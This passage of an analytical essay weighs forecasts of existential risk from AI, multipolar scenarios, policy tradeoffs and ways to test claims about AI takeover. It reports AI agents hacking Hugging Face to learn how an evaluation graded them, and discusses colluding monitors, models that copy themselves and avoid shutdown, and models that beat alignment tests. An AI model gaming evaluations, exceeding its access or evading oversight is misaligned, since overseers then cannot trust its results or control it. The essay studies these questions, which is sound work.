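The forecaster Eli Lifland used Carlsmith's six premises in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and got 30 per cent, six times Carlsmith's result. His estimates for the premises were 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 per cent. On a log scale, about three-quarters of the gap comes from premises three and five, where he roughly doubled Carlsmith's numbers.

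Critics think the method also lowers the answer. People dislike giving very high probabilities, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a smaller product. Someone who gives every premise 50 per cent gets 12.5 per cent from three premises and 1.6 per cent from six. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith shared the worry, so he added a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent. It also gives about 5 per cent, though he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

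A second problem is that people may not revise their estimates enough as they go down the list. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. A competent world fails each of five tests 20 per cent of the time, and an incompetent one 80 per cent. Before the first test, the chance of failing any particular one is 50 per cent. Multiplying five of those together gives 3 per cent, but the real chance of failing all five is 16 per cent. After four failures, people should be nearly sure that the world is incompetent and put the chance of a fifth at about 80 per cent.

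Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer if each estimate takes the earlier failures into account. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog says he did this when he put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. He multiplied the probabilities that people build superintelligence (90 per cent), that ordinary training fails to align it (30 per cent), that better methods also fail (30 per cent), that people don't shut it down after a near miss (40 per cent), and that the AI is capable of defeating humanity (80 per cent).

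Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that Bentham's Bulldog had still fallen for the fallacy, partly by leaving out other routes to disaster, such as people using an aligned AI to do something terrible. Bentham's Bulldog had put that risk at 8 per cent elsewhere in his review. If the two risks don't overlap, the total is nearly 11 per cent, four times the risk without this route.

Harms also shows that a long list can make disaster look likely. A seemingly modest guess that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century implies a 63 per cent chance of disaster within the century. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a similar mistake. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each 5 per cent because anything less feels dismissive, the total is 40 per cent. If the true figure for each is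 1 per cent, the total should be under 10 per cent.

### Is it survival that needs everything to go right?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares objects that Carlsmith's argument makes catastrophe less probable with each added premise. Soares thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive, so a longer list of conditions should lower the probability of survival instead. He assigns probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent to the premises in the three-premise version of the argument, which multiply to 77 per cent.

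Carlsmith answered that such an argument depends on whether humanity needs everything on the list. People might survive even if AI arrives soon, or a mediocre research community might solve an alignment problem that turns out to be easy. He also doubted that his six premises leave out many routes to a takeover by power-seeking AI. Any such route must involve enormous damage and a permanent loss of human power, and nearly all the likely ones involve a hard alignment problem.

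That is a good defence of a narrow estimate, but the 5 per cent figure excludes misuse and gradual disempowerment, so it doesn't measure the total risk from AI. Carlsmith calls it a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit his premises.

How much an extra route adds depends on where it branches off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula with two routes:

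p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that people build transformative AI, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. After a takeover, p₃ is the chance of doom by a first route, and p₄ is the chance of doom by a second route if the first doesn't happen. Only an AI that is both well aligned and willing to accept correction avoids both routes. If, for illustration, the four values are 80, 50, 40 and 50 per cent, the total chance of doom is 28 per cent. Closing off the first route lowers the total only to 20 per cent, because some of the worlds spared the first route still end in doom by the second. Halving the chance of a takeover halves the total, to 14 per cent. An argument against a shared early step therefore lowers the total more than an argument against a single route.

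Lifland suggests thinking about AI as players think about a board game, aiming for positions that make winning very likely. The world has to reach and stay in a condition where nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity, so it isn't enough for one AI system to behave well. Carlsmith thought a full account of good outcomes would bring in too much else, such as misuse and dangers unrelated to AI, but he agreed that this condition was important.

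The condition matters because a forecast that stops in 2070 can count a world as safe when it has only postponed the danger.

### Ten superintelligences

The assumed number of AI systems in control can also change the answer. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a case in which each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, humanity's chance of a good outcome is 10 per cent. If there is a large population of systems, about a tenth will be aligned with humanity, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer.

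Whether they would be depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people. Suppose there are ten systems, whose chances of being aligned are independent. The chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If people need three aligned systems, the chance is 7 per cent, lower than with a singleton. The middle column of the table is based on an even chance that the ten systems are independent or that they are either all aligned or all misaligned.

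| Aligned systems needed | All independent | Even chance of either | All alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

If all ten systems succeed or fail together, they are no safer than one. Ten copies of a single model would be close to this case, and so might ten models that different companies trained with the same methods and mistakes. But similarity can help when people need many aligned systems, because their best hope is that whatever works for one works for all.

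Adding more independent systems makes the threshold matter more. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and people are safe if at least a fifth of the systems are aligned. With ten systems, the chance of safety is 26 per cent, but with 100 it is about 0.2 per cent. If a twentieth is enough, the chance with 100 systems is about 98 per cent. Independence and the threshold therefore matter more than the number of systems, and they determine whether adding systems makes people safer.

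How many of the ten AI systems must be aligned depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small countries gain influence by joining coalitions, and humanity might do the same even if most AIs were misaligned. Harms imagines the opposite case, in which a single rogue AI threatens everyone with a weapon that could kill all life on Earth. All ten systems might then need to be aligned.

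Several AIs could also fight each other and kill people as bystanders. If one aligned system is enough to protect humanity from the others, the chance of such a war would have to exceed about 85 per cent to cancel the advantage of having several AIs rather than a singleton. If protecting humanity takes three aligned systems, having several AIs offers no advantage even before counting the risk of war.

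All these figures treat the outcome as either good or bad. In every version, a tenth of the systems are aligned on average. If the value of the future rose in proportion to the aligned systems' share of power, having one system or ten would be equally good in expectation. Preferring ten makes sense if a small share of power is enough to secure most of what matters, and MacAskill and his critics disagree about whether it is.

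### When good advice becomes bad advice

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend policies that make it more likely that several AIs survive. They add that anyone who thinks a single AI would be safer can reverse each recommendation. The case for other policies also depends on the expected end state.

| Policy | One actor will win | A stable balance will form | Competition will continue unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
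| Racing | May help if the winner would be much safer than its rivals | Gains little and may upset the balance | Worsens the problem, but stopping alone loses ground |
| Spreading AI widely | May prevent a takeover, or let a careless project win | Supports the balance if defence is easy | Adds competitors and makes agreement harder |
| World government | Decides who rules, for better or worse | Gives up a working balance | May be one of the few remedies |
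| Investing in alignment | Could decide everything | Adds protectors, if developers share the methods | Helps, but doesn't stop the race |

Suppose two projects are racing to build AI, and the winner will gain sole control. The careful project has a 50 per cent chance of aligning its AI, and its rival has a 20 per cent chance. If each is equally likely to win, there is a 35 per cent chance that the winning AI is aligned. Hurrying could raise the careful project's chance of winning to 80 per cent, but this is worthwhile only if the project keeps at least a 39 per cent chance of aligning its AI and its rival doesn't cut corners in response. If the race would instead end in a stable balance, the project would be giving up safety for little more than market share.

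Barak describes a similar conflict between controlling AI and distributing it. Fear of terrorists or rogue AI is a reason to restrict the best models to trusted users, while fear of dictatorship is a reason to give courts, journalists and the public access to them. He worries more about concentrated power, so he wants restrictions to target specific, measurable risks. Barak works for OpenAI, which benefits from wide access to its models, but the conflict he describes is real.

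Barak thinks the best argument for pausing AI development is that it would give more time for alignment research. But if companies could still sell their existing models, they might compete harder for customers during the pause. A pause could protect today's leaders from competition, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb. Intrusive inspections could also concentrate power in the hands of the inspectors.

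### Is any advice safe everywhere?

Barak suggests several measures that he thinks would help in most cases, including alignment research, better defences and stronger oversight of governments. Each helps against several dangers but can also fail.

Alignment research makes AI more likely to do what its controllers want, which is good only if they want good things. Suppose one group will control the first superintelligence, and there is a 70 per cent chance that its aims are good. Raising the chance of alignment from 50 to 90 per cent raises the chance of a good outcome from 35 to 63 per cent, but it also raises the chance of a human tyranny from 15 to 27 per cent. Most people would accept that trade because the chance of a misaligned AI in charge falls from 50 to 10 per cent, but someone who thinks a permanent tyranny would be much worse than extinction might not.

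Better defences can lower the number of aligned systems that people need. In the ten-system example, needing one aligned system instead of three raises the chance of safety from 7 to 65 per cent. Defences also make a single winner less likely. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI wins outright if it can prepare an attack before the second exists and has prepared a defence, so faster defence makes a balance between them more likely. Someone who believes that only a singleton can stop destructive competition would see this as a disadvantage.

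Detecting new viruses early, making vaccines quickly and checking orders for synthetic DNA are easier to recommend than some other defences. They would help against both natural and engineered pandemics. They also don't give anyone much power over anyone else, so they are useful under every end state in the table, though they might do little against a hostile superintelligence.

For oversight, Barak proposes AI monitors that can read far more secret material than any human inspector and then have their memories erased. He thinks today's models misbehave in ways related to the task they were given and don't secretly work together. If five monitors each miss half of all abuses, about 3 per cent will get past all five if their misses are independent, but half will if the monitors share the same blind spot or collude. Somebody also has to act on the monitors' reports, which a government that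 no longer needs its citizens might refuse to do.

Research on how to verify agreements is useful because it makes a pause, a treaty or a world government more practical if people later decide they need one, without committing anyone to these options now. Its value depends on having enough time to use the results. If one project could take control within weeks, governments would need inspection methods ready beforehand and would have to agree to use them before they knew which end state was coming.

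## What evidence could test a claim about the end state?

People could choose between these policies much more easily if they could tell early which end state was coming. But a claim about the end state can be consistent with almost anything that happens before then.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) looked for examples of goal misgeneralisation and found few, none of them harmful in itself. In goal misgeneralisation, an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. The lack of harmful examples could mean that goal misgeneralisation won't affect advanced AI, or that it affects only systems more goal-directed than those of 2023. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. One guessed that conceptual arguments deserved about 60 per cent of the weight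 and real examples 40 per cent. Another agreed that the details of what AI could do at the time mattered little to their view.

People can also accept that AIs usually behave well and still worry about misalignment. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90 per cent confident that today's AIs do roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If so, RohanS gives an 80 per cent chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligence, but still puts the existential risk from misalignment above 10 per cent because of the rare exceptions. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with that last step in a reply. Their disagreement is about the exceptions, so more evidence of ordinary good behaviour won't settle it.

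How far an observation should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if true) / P(observation if false)

Suppose someone gives a claim a 50 per cent chance, and thinks they would see a well-behaved chatbot 90 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 95 per cent if it is false. Seeing one should lower their confidence only to about 49 per cent. Seeing a thousand more wouldn't lower it much further, because whatever makes one chatbot behave well probably affects the others too.

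### Making a claim testable

Stating a rate helps make a claim about the end state testable. Suppose one person says that AI will cause a catastrophe at a rate of 20 per cent a year and another says 0.1 per cent. Someone who starts out undecided between them should be about 27 per cent confident in the higher rate after five years without a catastrophe, and 2 per cent confident after 20. If the higher rate is only 2 per cent a year, they should still be about 41 per cent confident in it after 20 years without a catastrophe.

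Years without a catastrophe are evidence about the risk only if the danger was already present, so anyone who expects the danger to begin with superintelligence can disregard all the years before it. Claims about gradual change are easier to test. If a theory predicts that labour's share of output will fall by two percentage points a year once AI can do most office work, economists could check the prediction within a few years of AI reaching that point.

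A claim can also be tested if the mechanism behind it should already be having weak effects. Hadshar found strong evidence for one such mechanism, specification gaming, in which an AI satisfies the letter of its objective but not the intention. For example, a healthcare system deployed in 2019 learned to predict patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than white patients who had fewer chronic illnesses. Hadshar also cites a study in which more capable agents, when given the wrong goal, strayed further from what their designers wanted. The change was sometimes sudden, which limits this kind of test because a mechanism that appears abruptly gives little warning.

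In 2023, Hadshar knew of no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power. Some cases now look like a weak form of it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. But the agents were seeking information about one test, which is far from what *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. To judge whether agents are getting closer to that, researchers need to know whether more capable agents take more access than less capable ones when both have the same opportunity.

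Finally, a claim about the end state can be tested if it implies that some other stage has to come first. Suppose a theory implies that a stage will certainly occur by 2035, while its critics put the chance at 50 per cent. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident in the theory should become 67 per cent confident if the stage occurs by then, and should abandon the theory if it doesn't. Without a deadline, the theory's defenders can always say that the stage is still to come.

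Arguments for a sudden takeover often require AI to speed up AI research first. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, used the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator. Outsiders can't easily check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

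Even a confirmed twofold speedup would establish only part of this stage. If the speedup stays at two, a decade of progress takes five years. An explosion requires the speedup to keep increasing, so a series of measurements would be much more useful than a single one.

### What forecasters on both sides expected

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project from April and May 2023 that tried to find out which observations would bring people who disagree about AI risk closer together. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and two experts in the field. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, suggested by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned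 participant spent 31.

The sceptics and the concerned group hardly persuaded each other. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

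The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most had to be answerable by 2030. One of the best asked whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

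An answer can change someone's estimate a lot even if the question has a small average effect. In one of the researchers' examples, a concerned person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25 per cent and finds a question with a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent, but the other answer would raise it only to 29.7 per cent. By the researchers' measure, such a question is worth only about 5 to 10 per cent as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

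The two groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds.

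The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

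So these sceptics largely accepted that AI would eventually become the dominant force, but disagreed about when. It is harder to tell how much of the agreement about bad outcomes came from the longer period, because the 1,000-year question also covered more outcomes. It included AI halving the human population or making people very unhappy. The forecasts for 2100 counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which would exclude a permanent tyranny over a prosperous population.

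These forecasts are from 2023, and some earlier ones have since been checked. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the institute's 2022 tournament found that experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated near-term AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that later occurred. This is a good reason to distrust dates as late as 2450, but it can't show which side was right about extinction, because both made the same mistake. Asking the 2023 participants about the Hugging Face incident would be more useful, since the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them.

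### Safe because it is weak

Some of the best recent evidence that AI is safe comes from systems that weren't capable of causing the harm in question, so it doesn't show whether a more capable system would be safe.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.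 Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

To see why the reason matters, suppose a model can cause a catastrophe only if it is capable enough, has a dangerous goal and gets past the safeguards:

risk = P(capable) × P(dangerous goal) × P(gets past safeguards)

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If the probabilities are 1, 30 and 50 per cent, the risk is their product, 0.15 per cent. If the chance of being capable enough rises from 1 to 50 per cent for the next model and the others stay the same, the risk is 50 times higher, at 7.5 per cent. The first figure was correct, but it gave almost no information about whether the model had a dangerous goal.

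METR's earlier reviews had similar limits. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on the models' limited capabilities. When METR assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, its confidence came partly from several weeks of use without a major incident (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). That record is good evidence that a model doesn't misbehave whenever it can, but weak evidence that it wouldn't misbehave if it had a realistic chance of success.

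An argument that relies on limited capability also needs good measurements of capability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so models score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

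Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. It is also hard to tell whether a model does well on an alignment test because it is aligned or because training taught it to beat the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants outside investigators to propose specific hypotheses about risk, find ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. A useful hypothesis about an end state would predict how a model's behaviour should change as its capabilities grow, so that a finding of low risk today could count for or against a claim of high risk later.

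### Starting with the bottlenecks

Some researchers think it is better to study what slows change than to argue about where it ends. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They criticise "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They find this view among both AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics.

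Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one of their examples. A determinist might say that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the delay, but ask how to make drug testing faster without making it less safe. They favour many defences against AI risk, including alignment, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

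Kapoor and colleagues want to test claims about recursive self-improvement. Most existing tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly. The researchers see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work, so they plan to keep giving AI agents long, messy research projects. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the agents wrote. This is a good test of an intermediate stage because the researchers can repeat it with each new generation of models, and it would be evidence against their view if reviewers started accepting the papers.

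People who argue from the end state reply that a bottleneck can explain why something is late, but not why it would never happen. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's case that AI progress won't stop at the human level, noting that once computers can do a task, they usually go on to do it far better and faster than people. On this view, experts' rejection of AI-written papers in 2026 is weak evidence about the systems of 2036. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates each main claim about imminent superintelligence into a view about AI's direction and a view about its speed and scale. Evidence of delay counts mainly against the view about speed and scale.

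Some bottlenecks slow down only those who follow the rules. Clinical trials slow down a drug company because it obeys the regulator, but they wouldn't slow down an AI that was making a weapon in secret. Physical limits, such as the time it takes to build a factory or grow cells, apply to everyone.

But delay can change the end state if it slows the dangers more than the remedies. In the earlier model with only a good and a bad end state, halving the rates of reaching both leaves the eventual odds unchanged, while halving only the rate of reaching the bad one lowers its chance from two thirds to a half. So Kapoor and colleagues need evidence that institutions use the extra time well, not that bottlenecks will last forever. Studies of how organisations adopt AI could provide some of that evidence.

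### Which past is AI like?

Because there is so little direct evidence, people rely on history. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, including large mammals on most continents.

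The comparison with extinct mammals shows that one species can destroy another without hating it or planning to. But people design and test AI systems and decide how many to make, while mammoths had no such control over humans. Large mammals survived better in Africa, and one common explanation is that they evolved alongside humans there and had time to adapt. If that is right, the example supports both the concerned group's fear and the view that the speed of change matters.

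In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet instead of treating it as a separate species. These technologies took decades to change how people live, partly because businesses had to reorganise around them. Hospitals and law firms should need to reorganise around AI too, but the comparison is weaker if AI can do the reorganising itself, which electricity could not.

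Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, in which AI went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This rapid progress is strong evidence that human ability isn't a natural stopping point. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won, while a company testing a drug may have to wait years for one result.

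Driverless cars are a slower example. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how Waymo spent more than a decade on development before opening its fully driverless taxi service, starting in sunny suburbs with simple street grids. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg thinks today's AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that their unreliability protects people from a takeover for now, but not forever. He worries more about what happens as people rebuild their work around AI to make it reliable. Waymo's history supports the idea that patient development can make a capable system reliable, but regulators could keep its cars off the road until they were ready, and nobody has that much control over software that anyone can download.

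The rise of agriculture is better evidence about whether competition can impose a way of life that nobody chose than about how fast AI might do it. Historical comparisons are most useful when they cover several cases that differ in the feature that matters, because it is too easy to pick a single vivid example to fit a conclusion already reached. To learn whether a slow start protects the weaker side, for instance, a historian could compare many encounters between unequal societies, including some in which the weaker side survived.

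### Tests for the main claims

The table applies the same criteria to the main end-state claims. Its predictions cover the next few years and are weaker than the claims.

| End-state claim | What to expect soon | What would count against it | A study that could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI steadily pursues one goal | Stronger models show the same unintended goal in unrelated tasks | Unintended goals stay tied to particular tasks as models improve | Test saved copies from one training run on tasks unlike those in training |
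| Such AI seeks catastrophic power | More capable agents take more access than their tasks need | Capable agents leave useful access alone, even when they expect nobody to notice | Offer agents spare access, and vary its usefulness and the chance of detection |
| One actor takes control | The leader pulls further ahead as AI does more of the research | Leads stay short although AI does most of the research | Audit rival companies' unreleased models on the same date |
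| Competition wears away what people value | Firms and AI agents that drop costly restraints gain ground | Restrained ones keep their share for years without legal protection | Let agents copy successful strategies over many generations, and track real market shares |
| People lose influence as AI replaces them | Governments respond less to groups whose work AI has taken over | Those groups lose income but keep their political influence | Compare similar regions that automate at different times |
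| The end state is permanent | AIs can pass their goals on to successors almost unchanged | Goals keep drifting despite serious efforts to preserve them | Have AIs train long chains of successors and measure the drift |

Researchers have begun to gather evidence on several rows by measuring coherence, estimating the gaps between developers, and testing how cheating spreads among agents. Following the same mechanism through several generations of increasingly capable models would be most informative, but none of this work does that yet.

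Permanence is the hardest claim to confirm. Researchers would need to observe about 300 successful handovers in a row, from one AI to its successor, to be fairly confident that the chance of a change in goals was below 1 per cent each time. For a regime to last a million years, that chance might need to be far lower. Evidence against permanence is easier to find, because a few failures in a short chain would show that the method of preserving goals doesn't work yet.

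Before starting any of these studies, researchers could ask the claim's defenders and critics how confident they would be in it after each possible result, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. If no result would change either side's confidence, the study wouldn't test what they disagree about.
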